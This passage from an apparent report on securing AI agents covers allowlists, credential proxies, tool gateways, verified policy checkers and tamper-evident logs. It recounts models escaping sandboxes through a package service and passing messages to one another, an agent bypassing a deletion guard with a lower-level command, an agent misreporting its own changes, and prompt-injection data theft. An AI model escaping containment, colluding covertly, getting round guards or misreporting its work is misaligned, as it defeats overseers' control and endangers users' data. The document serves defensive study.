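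All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they measure how reliably that prompt worked but are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in general. According to Anthropic, a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

Two measures outside the model would have stopped the theft. A network rule could have blocked the external address, and a file boundary could have kept Claude from reading the credentials folder. A credential proxy could have let Claude use the cloud service without the key being in any file it could open.

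The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise. When Anthropic's staff shared it on Slack for discussion, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic then added a distinctive string to the thread to detect whether an agent had picked up the text.

### What an allowlist entry grants

Blocking unknown addresses does not stop data from leaking through an approved one. An outside party reported such a leak in Claude Cowork. Cowork's egress proxy, the program through which the virtual machine's outgoing traffic must pass, allowed connections to Anthropic's API because the product can't work without them. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder through the API's file-storage function. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination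 was approved, and the files went to the attacker's account.

Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that destination. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but approving its API for model calls had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

To fix the leak, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes API requests only if they carry that machine's own session token, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make the server fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put this check in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, an attacker with full control of the virtual machine could presumably disable the proxy. A proxy on the host could probably make the same check more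 safely, but it would add another privileged program there.

An approved server can also pass data on by itself. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a tool for running code in isolation. Researchers at the security startup AIR found that an agent could send an approved server a specially made digital certificate, which caused that server to contact one controlled by an attacker. The sandbox never connected to the attacker's server, so its network filter had nothing to block. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, and Vercel told AIR that it needed time to find a fix.

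Rules therefore need to cover more than the destination. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, describes a gym's agent whose rules limited which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying every action to a person, an operation, a resource and a condition. For the office assistant, "may contact the mail server" would become "may send one message from this employee to Dana during this task". A network proxy can enforce that rule only if it can read the request, so the mail tool should still enforce it, with the proxy as a backup in case a script bypasses the tool.

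### Closing network access during a task

Permissions can also shrink as the task goes on. Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment company's report with two of a firm's ledgers every night. At the start, the agent is allowed to fetch the report, read both ledgers, open a support case with the payment company and post a summary to the finance team.

When the report arrives, the trusted software withholds it from the model until it has withdrawn access to the payment company, including the support function, and every enforcement point has confirmed the change. Later, the agent reads a ledger entry in which an attacker has written an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to open the case, but the tool check blocks it. If the agent tries to connect directly, the network check blocks the connection.

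The agent can still post its summary, but the format allows only a status and totals, with no free text. An attacker therefore has little room to hide account data in the summary.

Dongol's monitor withdraws tools when an agent reads untrusted text, whereas this design withdraws them when the agent reads sensitive data. The drawback is similar. If the ledgers reveal a real problem, the agent cannot open a support case in the same task, and someone has to authorise a new task. Silverlock acknowledges that the design cannot prevent leaks through a compromised destination that is still approved, and does not measure how often the design would block useful work.

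Using both a tool check and a network check helps most when they fail for different reasons. A bug in the mail tool should not open the network, nor should a mistake in the network settings grant access to a tool. But in Silverlock's design, both checks use the same policy and the same record of what the task has read. An error in either the policy or the record could affect both checks, so they must refuse requests whenever the record is unavailable.

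### One shared gateway or a broker for each tool

A tool gateway is a shared service that forwards agents' calls to many tools and often holds the credentials for all of them. The alternative is a separate broker for each tool that holds only that tool's credentials.

A gateway gives the firm one place to set policy, keep a log and cut off access. With separate brokers, every developer has to store a key safely, and many do not. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) warns that automatic backups may copy a tool server's configuration files, including keys, to cloud storage. But an attacker who takes over a gateway may get every key.

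A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a firm has ten tools, and every program that holds keys has an independent 2% chance of compromise in a year:

| | Ten brokers | One gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one key | 18% | 2% |
| Chance of losing all ten | Almost zero | 2% |
| Average number of keys lost | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average loss is the same, but incidents at the gateway are rarer and larger. The average probably understates the harm from larger incidents, because an attacker can combine keys, for example by using one to read the payroll folder and another to send it out.

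The 2% is invented, and the real figures would differ between the designs. A gateway has more code and is a more attractive target, but a specialist team may look after it better. Ten brokers are not independent if they share a library.

### Gateway failures in 2025 and 2026

Smithery hosts tool servers written by other developers. In June 2025, GitGuardian found that a setting in Smithery's build system accepted folders outside a developer's own project. One such folder held a token that was meant for storing software images but also allowed its holder to run commands on more than 3,000 hosted applications. Most of these were tool servers, where an attacker could have collected the keys that customers sent. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had done so, and Smithery finished fixing the flaw two days after the report. The same coding mistake would have exposed far less if the token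 had been limited to image storage.

LiteLLM is a model gateway that forwards requests to many AI companies and manages the keys for them. Developers also install it as a library. It had two separate failures in the spring of 2026.

On 24 March, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. They searched machines for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attacker. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the compromise, as far as its developers could tell, to Trivy, a security scanner they ran on their own software. Users of the official Docker image were safe because it installs specific, unchanging versions of its dependencies.

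Sources differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible. That many downloads in 40 minutes would average almost 3,000 a minute, but LiteLLM normally gets only about 1,700 a minute across all versions. The average over 152 minutes is about 780 a minute, or 46% of the normal rate, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations automatically fetch the newest version.

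The second failure was in LiteLLM's own code. To check a caller's key, the gateway inserted the key into the text of a database query, so a specially written key could change what the query did. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, an attacker without an account could read the gateway's database and gain access to the credentials the gateway managed. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) reports attempts to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after it became public.

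Defending against one of these failures can make the other worse. PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases, and a three-day delay would have avoided the malicious packages. But delaying the repair to the key check by three days would have left a gateway exposed after attacks had begun. Developers who followed LiteLLM's advice in March and stayed on version 1.82.6 still had the key-check flaw, which affected every version from 1.81.16 until the repair in 1.83.7. PyPI therefore advises combining the delay with a scan for known flaws, so that developers can install security repairs without waiting.

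Convenience features have also exposed other gateways. IBM's ContextForge let users with developer rights write small filters for tool output. IBM's *Security Bulletin* of September 2026 reports that a filter could read the server's settings, including cryptographic keys and database credentials, which a user could then use to forge administrator tokens. A flaw in another product, MCP Gateway, let a malicious website reach the tools behind the gateway through a victim's browser. NVD's *CVE-2025-64443 Detail* notes that the default mode was unaffected because it does not listen on the network.

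These cases show that gateways fail and that the losses can be large, but they are not enough to conclude that gateways fail more often than separate brokers, since a flaw in a small broker with one key is much less likely to get a public notice.

A firm can get much of the benefit of both designs by centralising the policy and the log but not the keys. Each broker would get decisions from one shared policy service, write to one shared log, and hold only its own tool's key under a separate account. An attacker who took over the policy service could approve harmful requests but could not copy the keys. If the brokers refuse requests when they get no decision, the firm could stop the attack by switching off the policy service, without having to replace every key.

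### The package service in the OpenAI incident

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved a shared package service that nobody had treated as a security gateway. For some tasks, OpenAI blocked the models' sandboxes from the internet but let them reach this service, because the models still needed to install software. The service was a general-purpose third-party program that OpenAI ran internally, and it had internet access so that it could download packages.

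The isolation of every sandbox therefore depended on the package service doing nothing for the models except deliver packages. In effect, it was part of the mediation layer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three principles that failed there:

- Complete mediation failed because the service could make outside requests on the models' behalf.
- Information-flow control failed because models in separate runs could all write to the service and read from it, which let them exchange messages.
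- Least privilege failed because access meant for fetching packages gave the models much wider access to the network.

The inventory procedure would have revealed the problem because it includes working out the worst the service could do. A service with internet access and storage shared between sandboxes can connect the sandboxes to each other and to the internet. A narrower replacement might be a read-only store of approved packages, filled by a separate program that the sandboxes cannot contact.

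OpenAI had some warning. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the security team responded to an outage of the package service by removing exposed credentials and rebuilding the service, and the evaluations resumed. The people in charge did not yet understand how the service affected containment. OpenAI has since built controls intended to prevent a single compromised supporting service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks.

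### Can a capable model defeat these controls?

One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will find a flaw in whatever confines it. The OpenAI incident supports this, since the models used previously unknown flaws in the package service. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays a warning that an ordinary virtual machine has too much attack surface to hold a model with strong hacking skills.

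*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident exposed gaps in one implementation but does not prove that containment must fail. It also argues that explicit policies have advantages that a model's training lacks. People can read the rule behind a decision and check both the rule and the code that enforces it against a specification. Tightening a policy also never permits an action that was previously forbidden, because the new set of permitted actions is a subset of the old one.

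That last argument depends on correct enforcement, which is the point in dispute. A stricter policy would not have fixed an unknown flaw in the package service. Still, the reply shows that a designer can make such a flaw less useful. If the service had lacked internet access, a model that took it over would have needed another flaw to reach the internet.

The same reasoning supports keeping credentials outside the sandbox. If the mail password is stored next to the office assistant's code sandbox, a model that escapes can read the whole mailbox until someone changes the password. If the password is instead on another machine behind a credential proxy, the escaped model has a token for one message to Dana. To get more, it must attack the proxy through the few kinds of request it accepts.

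The model's good behaviour helps, but relying on it instead is not safe. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on a prompt-injection benchmark, and in 5% to 6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Both OpenAI figures come from tests after the incident, when staff already knew what to look for.

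Another form of the objection does not require any sandbox to fail. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that OpenAI's separately isolated models left instructions for one another in a shared service, and that these changed what the recipients did. Personal agents already share email, Slack and documents. Green argues that this is enough for a worm, in which a hostile message takes over one agent, which then sends it to the next. Anthropic had the same worry when it found that its internal agents could read the phishing prompt on Slack.

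A credential proxy offers little protection against a worm that spreads between agents, because the agents would be using channels they are allowed to use. Limiting whom each agent can message would slow the spread, and treating every message from another agent as untrusted data would make each agent harder to take over. But an assistant that must read mail from strangers and write to colleagues still has both abilities a worm needs to spread.

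## Checking the mediation code by review and proof

A policy checker can be in the right place, run in its own process and hold no unnecessary credentials, yet still have a bug that leaks the payroll file. A developer can look for such bugs by reading the code, or try to prove that the code has no bugs of a particular kind.

### What a reader can establish

Reading the code works well for checking its structure. In the office assistant's core, a reviewer can confirm that every call to the mail tool follows a call to the policy check, that the core refuses a request if the check crashes, and that only one function opens the password file. The reviewer will find it much harder to confirm that the check gives the right answer for every possible file path, because they have to imagine the unusual ones.

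Careful reading is also slow. NanoClaw's developers estimate that their 29,300 lines take an afternoon to read. Over four hours, that is about two lines a second, which would let a reader learn the program's layout but not check its logic. At an assumed careful rate of 200 lines an hour, the code would take about 18 working days, and an afternoon would cover 800 lines. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a blog post on security design, recommends keeping each trusted component small enough for one person to characterise in a sitting.

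AI code review can miss many bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs. A logic bug makes a program break a rule it should follow, often without crashing, and a mistake in a policy check would usually be of this kind. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the faulty code three times for each bug and found 11 of the 21. When the researchers also gave it the rule the code was supposed to follow, it found 20. When asked for an informal proof that the code was correct, the model found 8 bugs without the rule and all 21 with it.

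The bugs came from database, image and compression software, and the reviewer was a model, so human reviewers of policy checkers may do better or worse. But the gap between 11 and 20 is a good reason for developers to write the core's rules next to its code. One such rule might be that no request reaches a tool until the monitor has recorded a permission for it.

A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 bugs without the rules. It may have found some of them from memory, since the newer models could recall most of the bugs that were public by 2024. It found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised.

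Anthropic's researchers also found new flaws in two open-source programs that have many reviewers: the Rust compiler, which IronClaw depends on, and Linux's eBPF verifier, which AgentKernel depends on. The verifier inspects small monitoring programs before the kernel runs them.

### How Agenra checks a call

Some mistakes depend on the order of an agent's requests, so no single line of code contains them. In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) present a policy language for permissions that an agent can use up. They wrote its checker in Lean, a language for both programs and computer-checked proofs about them.

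In their main example, an agent reads a private report, extracts the public fields, looks up Alice's address in a directory and sends the fields to Alice, at most once. A request to send goes through these steps:

1. Python code receives the request and passes it to the compiled Lean program. The agent can refer to the text and the address only by the names of stored results, so it cannot claim to send the public fields while supplying the private report.
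2. The Lean program retrieves the stored values. It checks that the text is public and came from the extraction step, and that the address matches the directory's.
3. It checks that the user's permissions and the application's both have a send left, and deducts one from each.
4. The Python code calls the mail tool.

The code counts the send before calling the mail tool, which guarantees at most one attempt. If the tool fails, the agent can't try again, so a brief network fault can leave the report unsent. But an error message doesn't prove that the mail wasn't sent, because a server may send a message and then lose the connection before confirming it.

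### How a wider permission can break a task

Suppose a task may delete file A once and file B once. Agenra searches the permissions in order and charges the first one that matches and has quota left. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file:

| Agent's requests | Old policy: (1) B once, (2) A once | New policy: (1) A or B once, (2) A once |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | Allowed: A uses 2, B uses 1 | B refused: A has used 1, and 2 does not cover B |
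| Delete B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete A twice | Second request refused | Allowed: the requests use 1, then 2 |

The edit breaks a legitimate workflow and permits a forbidden one. A test that deleted B first would pass, and a reviewer comparing the two versions might notice only that the policy had become more permissive.

A better way of choosing permissions would not fully solve this. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give an example, based on earlier work on digital licences, with one permission for A or B and another for A or C. If the agent asks for A first, the checker must decide which permission to count the request against without knowing what the agent will ask for next. Using the first permission blocks a later request for B, and using the second blocks a later request for C.

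Agenra therefore lets a developer check an edit before using it. Write Adm(P) for the set of request sequences that policy P allows. An edit from P to P′ preserves every workflow if

Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′)

The set can be very large, so Lean compares the two policies one request at a time. Both policies start with unused quotas. Whenever the old policy can charge a request, the new one must be able to charge it too, and the same must hold for the next request with the remaining quotas, for sequences of any length. The widened policy fails after the first deletion of A, because the old policy can still charge for B and the new one cannot.

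The researchers wrote 51 policy revisions to test this. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved every workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. For 16 of the 21, Agenra only had to recognise a simple pattern, such as a higher quota or a new permission at the end of the list. The other five needed the full comparison. In separate timing tests, most checks took about a tenth of a second.

The researchers wrote the revisions themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence about the edits that administrators make in practice. The researchers did certify one real edit, in which the developers of Dyad, an open-source tool for building applications, raised a free-message quota from five to ten. A refusal to certify does not prove that an edit is harmful, because the method can fail to recognize a harmless edit.

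A certified edit can still be unsafe. For example, raising the report's send quota to two preserves every workflow but lets the agent send the report twice. Agenra checks for forbidden sequences separately, by trying every sequence of events up to a chosen length in a model of the tools. For the report task, this took 0.8 seconds for sequences of six events and 154 seconds for eight, so it is practical only for short tasks.

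### What Agenra still trusts

The proofs cover the Lean functions and depend on much else:

- the Python code that translates the policy, carries requests to the Lean program and calls the tools
- the Lean compiler and runtime
- the tools, which must do only what their declarations state
- the labels on data sources, the directory's addresses and the code that extracts public fields
- any person who approves a send

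The proofs also assume that the system handles one call at a time.

The Python layer deserves the most attention. It has to run exactly the operation that the Lean program approved, and a bug could make it send to a different recipient from the one that was checked. It also keeps the agent from issuing its own approvals, but only by controlling access to objects inside one Python process. The office assistant's code tool would therefore have to run in a separate process.

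In trials with live agents, an unprotected Qwen model sent the private report in 15 of 20 attacked runs. It sent the report in none of the runs protected by Agenra or by a simple guard the researchers wrote by hand. Agenra's proofs are probably more useful for changing a policy safely than for stopping attacks that a competent programmer would foresee.

### Cedar inside a larger service

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon. Its developers modeled its decision engine in Lean and proved properties of the model, for example that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. They test the production engine, written in Rust, against that model on large numbers of generated requests. Amazon uses Cedar in the gateway of Bedrock AgentCore, its commercial service for running agents.

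Cedar decides whether someone may perform an action on a resource, given the facts supplied with the request. It keeps no record of earlier requests, so a permission is never used up, and widening it cannot block a request that Cedar used to allow. But a developer who wants to limit the agent to one message must write separate code to count messages and pass the count to Cedar. Cedar will apply the limit correctly to the count it receives, but it does not check whether that count is right.

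A gateway also has to identify the caller, parse the tool call, translate it into Cedar's terms, add credentials and forward it. If the translation dropped the second of two recipients, Cedar would approve a different request from the one the gateway sent. Agenra's Python layer has the same weakness, though a hosted gateway has far more code around the decision. A buyer told that a gateway uses a verified policy engine should ask how much of the path from agent to tool the proofs cover.

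Unmitigated Risk describes a service for issuing digital certificates that runs Cedar in an enclave, an isolated virtual machine that can prove which software image it is running. The service produces fresh evidence of this for every certificate it signs, so a compromised program elsewhere cannot misreport which policy the service applied. The enclave also repeats other programs' checks before signing.

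Such evidence identifies the running code but does not show that the code matches its proofs. FlashProve, for example, creates a cryptographic proof that a particular language model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve's developers do not promise that their paper, Lean version and running code all describe the same system, so someone has to check the Lean statements by hand. Agenra narrows this gap by running the Lean functions themselves.

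### Why a model used as judge cannot be verified this way

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the difficulty to the lack of a specification. The seL4 team proved its kernel against a written specification, but nobody has written down which actions a judge should permit after every possible history. If somebody could, ordinary code could apply those rules and the judge would be unnecessary.

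Cryptographic systems have a small chance of failure, but their designers can bound it by assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. The obstacle with a judge is the lack of a comparable bound, rather than randomness alone.

Testing gives a weaker guarantee than proof. A judge with an error rate of 0.1% would make no mistakes on 3,000 random requests only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on 3,000 requests is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, but only for requests like the ones tested, and an attacker will look for different ones. FlashProve could show which model gave a verdict, using roughly 72 times the usual computation per GPU, but it could not show that the verdict was right.

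Defenders of model-based judges can answer that some rules depend on meaning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that formal policy languages cannot express words such as "sensitive" and "harmful", and Tether could not assess runs that had to be judged by the content of a permitted edit. A firm without a model-based judge may have to leave such rules unenforced or forbid a lot of useful work.

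They can also point to cases where fixed rules failed. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes an agent that was tidying up a code repository. A guard blocked it from deleting an old branch, so it tried a lower-level command that the guard did not cover. A permission classifier in the agent's own software stopped it. This is only one incident, but it shows that a classifier that judges the action itself can catch commands missing from a fixed list.

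A designer can add a judge without weakening the fixed rules by requiring every request to pass both. A mistaken judge could still block useful work or miss a subtle leak, but it could not approve a message that the rules forbid. A developer can prove that the surrounding code enforces this limit without knowing anything about the model. The judge, like AgentKernel's classifiers, stays in the trusted computing base (TCB) only for decisions that no fixed rule covers.

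### Proofs written by AI

The effort of writing proofs used to limit them to small programs. Proving seL4 took far longer than writing it. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see if it crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications, as РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains. It then proved that 239 library entry points would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

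The proofs cover the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Claude also repaired the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired versions. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, a case ordinary fuzzing would be unlikely to reach.

The proofs run to 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), but a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). Even the lower figure is about 750,000 lines per entry point, far too many for anyone to read.

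Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that nobody needs to read the proofs, because a small, verified checker rejects any that are invalid. If a model invents a step, it only has to try again. Proof checkers can have bugs, however. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had some, and that people guard against them by comparing versions of its checker written in different programming languages.

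If this method becomes routine, a core's total line count will matter less than the number of lines not covered by a proof. A developer could then keep a larger parser in the core and still have strong evidence that hostile input cannot crash it.

The method currently covers only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running in a model of Linux, so it excludes a policy server that handles several requests at once. A proof that a parser never crashes also doesn't show that the parser correctly distinguishes a path into the payroll folder from one into the budget folder. The developer would have to specify and prove that separately.

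AI also helps attackers. Unmitigated Risk relays security researcher Dino Dai Zovi's argument that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, unnecessary attack surface becomes that much more of a liability. This strengthens the case for removing code that the developer doesn't need and can't prove correct.

### Errors that passed the agents' own checks

Philipp tested how far AI agents can get in building verified software when no person reads their code. The agents built checkers for solvers, which are programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true. Security tools use solvers to search for attacks. Anyone can inspect an attack that a solver finds, but when the solver reports that none exists, it has to supply a proof for the checker to test.

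The agents wrote about 45,000 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust. Philipp's system requires a person to review the specifications, and it prevents the agents that write the code from changing them. In a later test with planted attacks, the verified checkers rejected every false proof. The errors were in the code around them:

| Component | What the existing checks accepted | How it came to light |
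|---|---|---|
| Code that prints the verdict | A version that printed "verified" for every proof it rejected | Planting errors on purpose |
| Two programs that read the same text | A false claim, because they split one symbol differently | The fourth independent review |
| A parser with no second version | 15 of 18 planted errors, three of which could let a false claim through | Independent review |
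| Guard on the specifications | Changes made with shell commands instead of the editing tool | Planted attacks |
| Test suite | All seven kinds of test that could never fail | Planted attacks |

In the first three cases, the agents' own checks had all passed. One agent, which Philipp had told to attack the system, changed the code that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing.

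Philipp repaired these gaps, and the same attacks then failed. But the guards still run under the same account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. That falls short of Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof. Nearly all the agents used the same model, so an agent reviewing another's work may miss the same mistakes.

Like Agenra's Python layer, the verdict-printing code turns a proved decision into an effect. This connecting code is usually short compared with the proofs, and a human reviewer's time is probably best spent on it.

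### Correct enforcement of the wrong policy

The first version of Agenra's own report policy required the text sent to Alice to be public but failed to require that it come from the report. In replays of recorded requests, Agenra correctly enforced this policy and allowed five sends that the hand-written guard refused.

The researchers added a rule that the text must come from the extraction step, which blocked all five. An agent could still run the extraction step on an attacker's text and send Alice the result, and blocking that required another rule. Each time, someone had to notice that the written policy was weaker than the intended one, because no proof about the checker could reveal it.

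A specification can also omit behaviour that matters. Philipp's specification for one checker requires that the claim be true whenever the checker accepts a proof. A checker could satisfy that specification and still copy its input to an outsider. Similarly, a proof that the office assistant's monitor never permits a forbidden request would not rule out the monitor writing the mail password to its log.

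In *The proof is in the spec*, a post from a verification firm, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs take less effort, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the ideal for agents as agreement between the user's words and the formal policy on every request, in every situation the agent can reach. No program can check this with certainty, because the words are ambiguous. "Send the result to Dana" might or might not allow a copy to Dana's deputy. The paper suggests restricting the form of the user's instructions. An office assistant could do this by asking the employee to confirm the recipient, the file and the number of messages in separate fields.

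Examples can catch some of the remaining mistakes. Before anyone writes the policy, a second person can list requests it must allow and requests it must refuse. Both lists matter. Agenra's search, for example, reports a policy as vacuous if it finds neither a forbidden sequence nor a useful one. Philipp's reviewers looked for counterexamples to each specification and kept each one they found as a permanent test.

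For the office assistant, the first list would include sending the summary to Dana, and the second would include sending it to the whole department. Retrying after a mail error could go on either list. Agenra's report policy blocks it, but an employee who needs Dana to get the summary today might prefer to risk a duplicate.

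## Keeping records, testing the boundary and limiting growth

Suppose a supplier receives the budget summary that the office assistant should have sent to Dana. The employee may have typed the wrong name, the model may have taken an address from a hostile email, or a script may have bypassed the mail tool. The firm can find out which of these happened only if the right program kept the necessary records.

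### What to record

For the message to Dana, a useful record would contain these fields:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Request | `request_07`, from this employee's session | Which task led to the message |
| Source of each argument | Recipient: typed by the employee. Body: written by the model after reading six emails and the budget | Whether outside text chose the recipient |
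| Policy version | Version 14, rule 3 | Which rules applied at the time |
| Decision | Allowed, no approval needed | Whether the check ran |
| Credential used | Session token for one message | What else the credential could have done |
| Expected effect | One message to Dana | What the check permitted |
| Result | Mail server accepted one message | Whether the effect matched |

Many logs don't record where a tool call's arguments came from. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. If the log also showed that the recipient's address came from a supplier's email, an investigator could start with that email.

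A log may even omit the arguments of a tool call. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) lists seven minimum fields from a draft internet standard, including the agent, the user, the tool, the decision and the time. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that such a list covers the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log could contain all seven fields and still not show who received a summary the agent sent.

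The layer should log its decision before it acts and the result afterwards, as two linked records. If it crashes between the two, an investigator can see from the unmatched decision that the message may or may not have gone out. In AGATE, Zhang and colleagues likewise store predicted effects and observed outcomes separately.

### What a hash chain proves

Three of the four assistants that Pirch and colleagues attacked let the agent delete an entry from its own log. Append-only storage prevents this by allowing new entries but no changes to old ones. An administrator can usually switch it off, so it protects the log from the assistant but not from someone who controls the machine.

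A hash chain reveals changes to records but doesn't prevent them. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint that changes when the data changes. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that gives each record a sequence number, the previous record's hash, and its own hash. The gateway computes the record's own hash from the sequence number, the previous hash, and the record's contents.

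The example below uses a toy hash function that a reader can check by hand, and leaves the sequence number out of the calculation. The function multiplies the previous record's hash by 7, adds a number that stands for the current record's contents, and keeps the last two digits.

| Record | Contents | Contents as a number | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the budget | 23 | 00 | 23 |
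| 2 | Send the summary to Dana | 58 | 23 | 19 |
| 3 | Send the payroll file to an outsider | 31 | 19 | 64 |
| 4 | Read the newest email | 12 | 64 | 60 |

Suppose an attacker deletes record 3. Record 4 still gives 64 as the previous hash, but the record now before it has the hash 19, so a program that checks the chain finds the break. If the attacker changes the 64 to 19, record 4's hash should be 45 (7 × 19 + 12 = 145), so the stored 60 is wrong.

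A more careful attacker would also change the 60 to 45 and renumber the record, and the shorter chain would then verify. Deleting only the newest record also leaves a valid chain. Detecting either change requires a copy of the old final hash, 60, stored where the attacker cannot reach it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for controlling robots, therefore signs the latest hash at intervals or sends it to a separate trusted service. An attacker can still remove records added since the last copy without being noticed, which means up to 60 records with one request a minute and one copy an hour.

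Checking a long chain is slow because the program has to recompute every hash. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree instead, so the work grows only with the logarithm of the log's length, to about 20 steps for a million records. Their guarantee covers only events logged before the logging program turns hostile.

Outside witnesses can also sign the latest hash, which stops an operator from showing different histories to different people. But as Unmitigated Risk notes, the operator still chooses what to submit.

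### Why the agent must not write its own log

A hash chain cannot show that a record was true when a program wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and making aider's runtime falsify the log as it ran. The runtime left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

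Records also go missing by accident. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the runtime rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault or a similar one affected 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the logs still looked complete.

Careful reading is not a reliable way to detect altered logs. The researchers changed one place in each of 115 logs and asked three models whether the logs had been altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals.

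A second log, kept outside the runtime's control, worked much better. It recorded the runtime's traffic with the model, the processes the runtime started and the files it changed. A program then compared the two logs in both directions. Using rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. Recording the processes mattered when the researchers made a runtime report failed tests as passed, both to the model and in its own log. The traffic record then contained the same false result, but the test process's exit code revealed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

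These tests covered five runtimes and tasks of at most seven minutes, under the assumption that the system's operator was honest. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps an outside record of this kind.

For the office assistant, a mediation layer running in its own process can write the main log, and the mail server can keep the second. A message that appears only in the server's log may have bypassed the layer. Zhao gives a constructed example in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external emails, but the mail gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the signed log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor should call the case undecided until another record, such as which program connected to the gateway, shows which explanation is correct.

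### Isolation and visibility

Many firms install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, this software could no longer inspect what the agent was doing, because the virtual machine appeared as one opaque process.

Anthropic responded by letting administrators export event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. Investigators can use the exported logs to reconstruct a leak, but not to stop one in progress.

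A firm could install a monitor inside the virtual machine, but an agent that took full control of the machine could disable it. The monitor would also be another privileged program that handles hostile input. A monitor on the host is safer and can record every file and network request that crosses the boundary, but it would miss a program searching the shared folder for passwords before sending anything. A sensible compromise is to use the outside monitor for enforcement and the main log, and to treat reports from inside as useful but unreliable.

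### Private data in logs

A log that stores every email the assistant reads duplicates the mailbox, often with weaker protection. Pirch and colleagues advise recording selectively and restricting who can read the log. For the message to Dana, the log needs the recipient and the source of the text, but a hash of the body is usually enough to show later which version the assistant sent.

The layer should use a keyed hash for short values such as salaries, because anyone can compute an ordinary hash of every plausible salary and look for a match. Nobody can compute a keyed hash without the secret key. Names and account numbers also identify people when they recur across many records, even if each record contains little.

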